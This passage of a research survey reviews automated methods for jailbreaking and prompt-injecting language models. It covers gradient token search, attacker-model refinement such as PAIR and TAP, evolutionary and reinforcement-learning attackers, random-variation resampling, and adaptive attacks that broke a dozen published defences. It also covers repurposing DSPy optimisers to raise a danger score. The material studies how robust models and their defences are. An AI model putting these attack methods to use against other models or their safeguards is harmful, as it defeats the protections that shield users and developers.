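Other researchers kept the agreeing opening and tried to fix its weaknesses. *TAO-Attack* first penalises refusals that come after the opening, then penalises harmless continuations. It reached a 100% success rate on AdvBench requests against Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. An earlier variant of GCG also reached 100% in the same comparison, so these three models are too easy to show which attack is stronger.

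Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, replaced the fixed opening with a goal drawn from the target model's own replies. Their program samples replies, chooses one that is both harmful and relevant as the next goal, and samples again after each round of optimisation. It also spends more effort on difficult requests. They call GCG "static" in yet another sense, meaning that its goal and settings never change. They report an ASR of 100% on 40 open models, using about 14 rounds of ten steps on average. On four of those models, the strongest of the older gradient attacks averaged 53.2%. However, the 100% is less impressive than it seems, because the scorer that chose the goals judged replies on the same five qualities as the scorer that counted successes.

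### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

Gradient attacks don't work when the tester can only send messages to the model. For that case, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to elicit a given behaviour, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model gets the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and tries again. The verdict is only yes or no, but the text of a refusal often indicates why the prompt failed.

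PAIR's standard setting is 30 separate conversations of at most three attempts each, so it uses at most 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 evaluations for GCG. PAIR therefore revises each prompt at most twice. Chao and colleagues chose this setting because many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones.

On JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. These figures are probably too low. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a filter model, as the judge because it rarely called a harmless reply harmful (7% of the time, on 100 expert-labelled replies), but it also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. When the judge misses a jailbreak, the search continues and is sometimes recorded as a failure.

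Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, extends PAIR (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, *Tree of Attacks*, 2023). The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work. The program sends the rest to the target and develops only the highest-scoring ones. On a subset of AdvBench, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7.

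Mehrotra and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately on GPT-4 Turbo, where the full method had a success rate of 84%. With only one variation per prompt, the rate fell to 48%. Without pruning, it stayed within 12 points of the full method's rate, but the search took nearly twice as many queries. So the variations contributed more to the success rate, and pruning mainly reduced the number of queries.

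If PAIR or TAP fails, the reason may be the attacker model. Suppose each prompt it writes has a probability q of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in N prompts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 10%, 22 prompts are enough for a 90% chance of success. If q is 1 in 100,000, it takes about 230,000. After 90 failed queries, a tester can't tell whether no prompt would work or this attacker model rarely writes one that does. *Red-TTT* (2026) makes this point about attackers that don't learn during the test. Extra queries rarely help them on hard behaviours, where very few of the prompts they tend to write would work.

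Feedback raises q if the attacker model can use it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having an attacker model try to make an OpenAI model break instructions from its developer. The attacker had the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as one sequence in which it could see the earlier results. The sequence had a higher success rate, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. This seems to conflict with PAIR's preference for many short conversations. One possible explanation is that recent models are better at learning from a long series of failures than the attacker models of 2023 were.

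PAIR and TAP also try to get the harmful reply with a single message. According to *AJAR* (2026), recent attacks increasingly involve planning and escalation over several messages. A program that runs them must track branching conversations and decide which to abandon or rewrite. A search limited to single messages does not test for failures that appear only late in a conversation.

### Evolutionary search

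An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts instead of improving one at a time. The program alters copies of the best prompts, scores them, drops the weakest and repeats. *TAO-Attack* describes AutoDAN, an early example, as a genetic algorithm that evolves readable prompts. In that paper's comparison, AutoDAN succeeded on all requests against Vicuna but only 26% against Llama 2.

Older programs altered prompts by fixed rules, such as swapping parts of two prompts, while newer ones use a language model to alter them. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model writes each new candidate after reading some earlier attempts and a critic model's feedback on them, which includes a numerical score and written comments. The program stores promising candidates in a database and shows several to the writer model in the next round. This gives the writer model more information than PAIR's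 yes-or-no verdict, and a failed candidate can still be useful later. The search needs only the target's replies.

If the program keeps only the highest-scoring prompts, the population soon consists of near-copies of one idea. Rainbow Teaming, which *AutoRISE* (2026) lists among methods that search over individual prompts, addresses this with quality-diversity search. It sorts prompts into categories and keeps the best in each, even when some categories score far below others. For a tester who wants a list of a model's different weaknesses, this is more useful than fifty versions of the strongest attack, but it uses queries on weak categories.

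Nasr and colleagues also compared their evolutionary search with people. On a selected set of prompt injection tasks, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore failed in nearly a third of the cases where an attack was possible. The people had the advantage of numbers, since more than 500 took part and only one had to succeed in each case.

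### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In PAIR, the attacker model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the attacker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of prompts that have worked. In each session, Nasr and colleagues' attacker makes five attempts at a goal and receives the reply and a score after each. The best score counts as the session's score. The attacker runs 32 separate sessions for each example, or 160 attempts, and training then makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring sessions. The attacker started as a model without safety training.

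A trained attacker may memorise what works for the goals it has practised on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tests for this with goals and a measure of success that were not used in training. The attacker still did better than the model it started from. Testing this way is appropriate if the attacker will be used to measure a new kind of harm.

The largest example is GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues built at OpenAI. They trained the attacker alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when a defender fails, and a defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods. When trained against a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, but varying the defenders made it look for the weaknesses of each. The training used about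 as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent models.

GPT-Red is mainly a prompt injection attacker, and its published results are about injection, but its training also included jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, the reward depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation or similar change, because the reply would tell the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Without such rules, a search would count many unimportant attacks as successes.

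Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks they had kept out of training. The two solved the easier tasks at a similar pace, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This suggests that training helps most on hard tasks, and that attackers with similar scores on an easy benchmark may perform very differently on a harder one.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a simulated injection exercise with scenarios kept out of that training, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model. However, the model had already learned to resist this attacker, and a differently trained one might do better. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

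Most of these attackers stop learning when the test begins, but *Red-TTT* keeps updating the attacker's weights during the attack, separately for each behaviour. This makes it harder to distinguish training an attacker from running a search, and a tester who reports only the number of queries would leave out the computation used for the updates.

### Random variation and resampling

The simplest method tries random variations of a request without learning from earlier results. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the capitalisation and spelling of a request, sent each version to the model, and stopped when a judge flagged a reply as harmful. People then checked the flagged replies. Because Best-of-N uses no feedback to choose the next version, it is a useful baseline for methods that do. A search that can't beat it at the same budget is gaining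 nothing from its feedback.

Best-of-N used up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests and succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6% against Claude and none against Gemini. On GPT-4o, 100 versions of each request were enough to succeed on 50%, and cost $9.

Some of these successes are luck, because a model that usually refuses a request may occasionally answer it. To measure this, Hughes and colleagues also sent the unaltered requests 500 times. Randomly changing the requests raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of repetition alone, depending on the model. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. An attacker who gets a harmful reply once therefore may not be able to get it reliably.

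Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with N, the number of prompt versions tried. They fitted the power law −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to the first 1,000 versions and predicted the ASR at the full budget (7,200 to 10,000 versions) with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve follows a power law exactly, so predictions far beyond the tested budget are doubtful.

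The calculation also assumes that all N attempts are different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if the program sends the same prompt each time to a model that always gives the same reply, 10,000 attempts count as only one. It recommends counting the distinct replies for each behaviour and dividing by N. A result near 1 means that the attempts were different.

If 10,000 random variations of a prompt all fail to jailbreak a model, the model is probably robust to minor changes in wording. The result is little evidence of robustness to prompts that take a different approach to the request, because random spelling changes will almost never produce them.

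### Old methods on newer models

GCG, PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N all date from 2023 or 2024, and their best-known results are on models that are now out of date. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three old attacks on newer open models: GCG, PAIR and a template attack that picks at random from eight known ways to disguise a request. These are the success rates on HarmBench after at most ten steps.

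| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, fully trained | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The old methods evidently still work on small open models. GCG looks weakest, but Ehghaghi and colleagues ran it for only ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 evaluations, which is half a percent of the usual number. The table shows that GCG performs poorly with so few evaluations, but not how it would perform in a full run.

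In the two Qwen3 rows, extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A tester who used only one of these methods would have concluded that the training worked or that it backfired, depending on which one they chose.

Leading commercial models are harder to break with old attacks, but not uniformly so, as *Jailbreak Foundry*'s results on GPT-5.1 showed. Old figures are also unreliable baselines. GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B is 2% according to Chao and colleagues, 32% according to Geisler and colleagues and 54% in *TAO-Attack*. The first two studies used the same number of steps and candidates but different behaviours and judges, which alone may explain the gap between 2% and 32%.

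### The families side by side

The costs in this table are typical published settings for one behaviour, except where it says otherwise.

| Family | Access | Feedback | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided tokens (GCG) | Weights and gradients | Probability of an agreeing opening, or a judge's score in newer versions | About 256,000 evaluations | Replies that agree and then turn harmless; jailbreaks in ordinary language |
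| Attacker model (PAIR, TAP) | Replies only | Text of the reply and a judge's verdict | At most 90 queries for PAIR; about 29 on average for TAP against GPT-4 | Approaches the attacker model seldom thinks of; failures late in a conversation |
| Evolutionary search | Replies only | Numerical scores, sometimes with written criticism | Depends on the size of the population and the number of rounds | Ideas that score badly at first; loss of variety |
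| Reinforcement learning | Replies; GPT-Red often sees word probabilities too | A reward for each success | 160 attempts per example in Nasr and colleagues' version; a very large training run for GPT-Red | Weaknesses that never came up in training; targets trained against the same attacker |
| Random variation (Best-of-N) | Replies only | None, except when to stop | Up to 10,000 queries | Anything that requires learning from a failed attempt |

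## Do defences that pass fixed tests hold up against attacks tailored to them?

A defence is anything a developer adds to make a model harder to attack, such as a filter, an extra instruction or another round of training. Researchers who propose one usually report an attack success rate (ASR) near zero. The rate has rarely stayed that low when someone else designed an attack for that defence. Image classifier researchers learned this several years before chatbots became popular.

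### The lesson from image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such pictures. They advised people proposing defences to test them against the strongest known attack and to show that an attacker who knows about the defence still fails, but most of the papers they examined had done neither.

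Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The standard attack follows the classifier's gradient to find a change to a picture that causes an error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, so the attack failed even though such changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. A defence that trained the classifier on attacks recomputed throughout training held up better, and the classifier still got 47% of the altered pictures right.

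They also listed signs that an attack is failing because of a flaw in the attack itself. One sign is that random guessing finds failures that the gradient search misses, and another is that an attacker with less information does better than one with more. These checks are useful for language models too, where Best-of-N can serve as the random guessing.

After this, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. Often the developers had reused an attack designed for a different defence. Others had optimised a score that did not track whether the attack succeeded. GCG's search for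 an agreeing opening later had the same fault. The developers of twelve of the defences accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, though AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, appeared the same year. A checklist can't replace tailored attacks either. When Carlini and colleagues published one in 2019, they warned that a completely ineffective defence might satisfy every item.

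### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that people working on language models had forgotten all this. They thought the adaptive testing of language model defences was worse than that of image defences a decade earlier. USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, later put their paper on its 2026 programme.

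They attacked 12 defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to the input. Spotlighting marks which parts are trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an instruction that a search program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
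- The filters are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspect text. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

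For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best from four kinds: gradient-guided search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and human attackers. They gave the trained attacker the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence. The evolutionary search could send the target up to 800 queries per scenario. They checked every success by hand to make sure the attack had not merely fooled the scoring.

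They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an AI agent ordinary tasks in simulated email, travel and messaging software and plants an instruction in the material it reads. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The first figure in each cell of this table is the ASR of AgentDojo's own fixed attack, and the second is that of the evolutionary search. Meta-SecAlign has a separate column because it is a Llama model with its defence built in. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when not under attack.

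| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign 70B | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
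| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better. The trained attacker succeeded on every HarmBench behaviour against Circuit Breakers and on 98% against RPO, where a gradient attack reached 96%. It succeeded in every case against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the assigned one, with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

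Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, compared with 96% under tailored attacks. Spotlighting's rate rose similarly, from 1% to above 95%, but the 1% was measured with Spotlighting added to Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. When Spotlighting was applied to Gemini instead, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time, hardly less than with no defence.

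The top row matters more than the headline figures, because the search also does far better than the fixed attack when there is no defence. A defence's effect is the difference between its row and the top row. On Gemini, MELON appears to stop everything under the fixed attack (30% falls to 0%), but under search it stops only 11 successes in 100. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score on that test.

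PIGuard is the only one of the seven added defences that clearly reduced the search's attack success rate on all three models, by between 26 and 32 percentage points. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would last if someone adjusted the filter to raise fewer false alarms.

### Why the fixed tests misled

Developers of training defences and filters usually start from published attacks, so a test made of similar examples mostly measures how well a defence fits the attacks it was built from. In other areas of machine learning, an overfitted system is still useful for familiar cases, but an attacker has a strong incentive to look for unfamiliar ones.

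He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The defences they studied check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, rather than whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. An attacker can reword the text until it no longer looks suspicious, but can't change the request. He and colleagues also argue that generating more training examples does not solve this, because a program rewarded for successful attacks tends to find one trick and repeat it. Thousands of examples may therefore cover only a few kinds of attack.

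Nasr and colleagues point out that training on attacks gave image classifiers some real robustness when developers generated new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack they used.

Fixed prompts are only part of the trouble, since some of the developers had run optimisation attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports tests with several, including some that manipulate the model's internals. But a general-purpose attack can fail for reasons of its own. Ordinary GCG succeeded against Circuit Breakers on only 2% of HarmBench behaviours in Geisler and colleagues' tests, and someone who stopped there would have called the defence excellent. (As early as 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) had reported 100% with a white-box attack that skips words and optimises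 the numbers that represent them.)

A defence that passes a test its developers call adaptive may still fail against a better-tailored attack. The developers of JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity, reported an ASR of 0% against a version of GCG that they had adjusted to the defence. They did not describe the adjustment in detail or release the code. Another team found in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that ordinary GCG also failed, but that it succeeded after they replaced its objective with one designed around JBShield.

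Knowing the defence helps an attacker, but perhaps less than the phrase "tailored attack" suggests. Against MELON on a Llama model, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time with no information that MELON was in use, and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Most of this success therefore came from running a strong search on the defended system and using the results to improve the attacks. Developers can do this much more easily than they can invent a new attack for each defence.

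The search also needs enough time. The trained attacker made almost no progress against Data Sentinel at first, then found a few partial successes midway through its training and improved quickly. A tester who stopped the search early might have reported that the defence worked.

### People against the search program

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest to plant instructions in AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both the participants and Nasr and colleagues' search attempted, the participants together succeeded on 100% and the search on 69%.

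The gap between people and the search is smaller than these figures suggest. The 100% is a crowd's combined result, while the 69% comes from a single run of a program whose results vary a good deal between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios. So the search did about as well as a strong individual, but one run of it did not match several hundred people with different ideas.

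Contest participants also attacked the same scenario with and without each defence, which gives a rough measure of whether the defence slows people down. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Success rates were higher with PromptGuard on five of six models. MELON was the exception and lowered the rate on five of six, from 11.1% to 0.4% in the best case. Each comparison covers one scenario and only the people who chose to attempt it, so a higher rate with a defence probably doesn't mean that the defence does harm. The results do suggest that most of these defences were not much of an obstacle.

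*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer. Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

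By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1% of this contest's attacks, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Those figures come from replaying attacks that people had written against earlier models, so they don't show that the contest is losing its power to find weaknesses. When researchers save a contest's successful prompts and reuse them on new models, the prompts become another static benchmark and go out of date like the others. Dziemian and colleagues expected this and plan to hold new rounds every quarter.

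Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then attacked four Gemini models and three open-weight models with a stronger search. In each scenario, sixteen AI agents in eight teams of two look for a successful injection. They share notes and a list of the best attempts, and may use up to 320 queries between them. The planted instruction asks for a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model gets no credit for refusing merely because an action looks malicious. The researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models to test only the models themselves. These are the ASRs within the first 150 queries, on 100 scenarios, with two different models as the attacker.

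| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |

With the full 320 queries, Argon succeeded against itself in 34% of scenarios. A tester with only the weaker attacker would have given Argon a perfect score, as earlier testers did with fixed prompts. A search result therefore depends on how capable the attacker model is and can go out of date when a better one appears. Kurakin and colleagues did not run people and agents on the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether the best automated attackers have caught up with the best people.

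Weaker automated attacks still miss many vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a version of TAP adapted for prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, but at least once on 30% of tasks when run four times. The attacker model sometimes refused to write the attack because of its safety training.

### How far the results reach

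Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their figures are little help in judging how much trouble a defence causes an attacker with less money or patience. They also warn against ranking defences by these scores, because they used each original paper's benchmark and chose different attacks for different defences. Comparisons within the AgentDojo table are safer because the scenarios and the search are the same throughout.

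Other teams have found the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published injection defences earlier in 2025, with success rates above 50% against each, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). A study by He and colleagues tested seven of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken, using two small open models. On Qwen3 4B, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points.

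A difference in method could at least partly explain the smaller gap. He et al. took the worst result from several fixed attacks, whereas the fixed figure in Nasr et al. comes from a single template, so part of the large rise in the AgentDojo table may reflect a weak starting point. However, He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. This probably widened their gap by making the adaptive attacks look more successful than they would be overall. It seems safe to say that fixed tests overstate how robust these defences are, but not to quote a single number for how much.

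The evidence is thinner for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Only two of Nasr et al.'s 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and both results come from HarmBench, where a model rather than a program judges success. The manual checks make it unlikely that the judge's errors explain success rates of 98% or 100%, but the sample is small even with JBShield as a third defence. Zloczower et al. (2026) provide related evidence from a survey of 15 defences meant to stop people removing a model's safety training by training it on harmful data. They found that these defences hid the harmful behaviour without removing it, which fixed attacks had failed to reveal.

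### Defences tested this way since

Some developers had made only modest claims for their defences. *SecAlign* (2024), which describes Meta-SecAlign's predecessor, states that its method is not a standalone solution to prompt injection. The revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) calls the work an initial step. It still reports 1.9% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, along with results against GCG, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable. The 1.9% alone gives a very different impression of the model from the 96%.

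Other researchers now tailor their attacks to each defence they test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refined its attacks separately for each defence.

A defence from He and colleagues trains an agent to reason, at every step, about whether its next action follows from the user's request. It kept the ASR below 10% against each of six adaptive attacks, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. The older defences in the same study did much worse. But the same team designed and attacked the defence, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. The result will be more convincing if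 another team tries and fails to break the defence.

Another approach is to check the model's replies with ordinary program code instead of relying on the model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. The only one that held used code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

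Other systems fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they note that such systems work only for some tasks. When *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) set out a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, it was still unknown whether such defences could withstand a strong, optimised attack.

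Code of this kind needs a rule it can apply, such as "never print this password" or "never send money to a new account". Developers can seldom write such a rule for jailbreaks, because a program can't easily tell a harmful explanation from a harmless one on the same subject. The defences that look strongest against prompt injection may therefore do little against jailbreaks, which leaves developers relying on safety training and filters.

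## Do models that refuse fixed prompts still refuse once the prompt is optimised?

A low score on a fixed list may mean that a model is hard to jailbreak, or only that the list contains the wrong prompts. A tester can tell which by keeping the model, the harmful requests and the judge the same, and changing only whether a program may improve the prompt. Shamsi and colleagues published such a comparison in March 2026, in the student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They took three prompt optimisers that software developers use on ordinary applications and gave them a different goal, rather than writing their own attack program.

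### Ordinary tools with a harmful goal

The optimisers belong to DSPy, a toolkit for building software on language models. According to DSPy's guide, an optimiser needs a program to improve, a metric that scores the program's output, and a few example inputs. A company building a help desk might use the share of correct answers as its metric. Shamsi and colleagues used a danger score instead. The three optimisers work differently:

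- MIPROv2 runs the program on many inputs and keeps the examples that score well. A language model then drafts a range of possible instructions. The optimiser tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of inputs, and fits a statistical model to the scores to help it choose what to try next. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, tested the original version on seven ordinary tasks, and it beat the alternatives on five.
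- GEPA relies on written criticism. A language model reads the records of earlier attempts, describes what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. The optimiser keeps several good prompts and combines their lessons. *GEPA* (2025) reports that a few attempts are often enough for a large improvement.
- SIMBA looks for inputs whose scores vary most from one run to the next. It then either has a language model write a new rule for the prompt or adds a successful answer as an example. At the end, as DSPy's documentation shows, it picks the prompt with the highest average score on all the example inputs.

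SIMBA's method seems well suited to jailbreaking because, if a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, the optimiser can learn from the difference.

### The results

Shamsi and colleagues drew 150 harmful requests, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench. The optimisers could change only the system prompt, which began as a one-line instruction to answer the question. GPT-5.1 scored each reply for danger from 0 to 1. A clear refusal scores 0, a reply with some content that could be misused scores around 0.3 to 0.6, and detailed, usable help with a crime scores above 0.9. Each optimiser searched for the system prompt with the highest mean score over all the requests.

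| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

All twelve optimised scores are higher than the starting score for the same model. These scores are not attack success rates. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that refuses half the requests and fully answers the rest, or from one that gives a borderline reply every time.

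The paper's text ranks GEPA above MIPROv2 on every model, but its table shows MIPROv2 ahead on Qwen and Llama. The comparison is also weak because MIPROv2 ran at a medium setting and GEPA at a light one.

SIMBA's search was also short, with at most four rounds of 16 requests each. If the other settings were DSPy's defaults, it needed about 1,600 replies from the target model, or between ten and eleven per request, whereas PAIR may use up to 90 queries on a single behaviour. A search that wrote a separate prompt for each of the 150 requests, instead of one system prompt for all of them, might have scored even higher.

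### A different order

Qwen has the second-safest score of the four models before optimisation and the worst after SIMBA. Someone choosing between the two open-weight models by their starting scores would have picked Qwen over Llama, but Qwen did worse than Llama under all three optimisers.

Qwen's fall in the ranking is more certain than its last place. Under SIMBA its score is only 0.018 higher than Gemini's, and under GEPA Gemini is clearly the worst. Claude has the lowest score in every column, so the fixed prompts correctly identified the safest model.

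Kendall's τ (tau) measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The four models here form six pairs, and SIMBA reversed two of them (Qwen with Llama and Qwen with Gemini), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

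The fixed prompts had already revealed most of the problem with Gemini. Its starting score of 0.645 was 83% of its score under SIMBA, compared with 35% for Llama, 13% for Claude and 11% for Qwen. A tester who saw that score would not need a search to conclude that Gemini was unsafe in this set-up. But the starting prompt told the models to answer, and Gemini may have followed that instruction more readily than the others. Shamsi and colleagues did not report scores without it.

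### Doubts about the design

The search changed the system prompt, which most chatbot users never touch. Anyone who downloads Qwen or Llama can write its system prompt, and so can a developer who pays for programming access (an API) to Claude or Gemini, but someone using the Claude or Gemini app usually can't. The figures for Claude and Gemini therefore apply to malicious API customers. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, so the same search on user messages might have achieved less.

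The final scores also may not come from held-out requests. Shamsi and colleagues call the 150 requests a training set and report means over "the evaluation set", without explaining whether the two differ. If they are the same, the scores are somewhat too high. A rough calculation suggests that picking the best of five equally good prompts by their averages over 150 requests would add at most 0.05 on average. Rules written to suit particular requests could add more. Reusing the requests is unlikely to explain Qwen's rise of 0.70, but it could easily explain a gap of 0.018.

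*AutoRISE*, from Microsoft, avoids part of this problem by testing its attacks on models that were not used in the search. Its attacks beat the strongest established jailbreak dataset by 17 percentage points on average, and by up to 16 points on leading models that the datasets rarely broke.

GPT-5.1 both guided the search and produced the final scores, so an optimiser could have raised the score by finding replies that GPT-5.1 overrated. Shamsi and colleagues chose a judge from a different family than any of the targets, which guards against bias towards related models but not against this kind of error. They checked only 25 replies by hand, fewer than two for each of the 16 scores in the table, and they could see each reply's score as they reviewed it. They also ran the search with a single random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

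The large increases for Qwen and Llama would probably survive all of these corrections. Small differences between models or optimisers might not.

### Fifteen rounds against an agent

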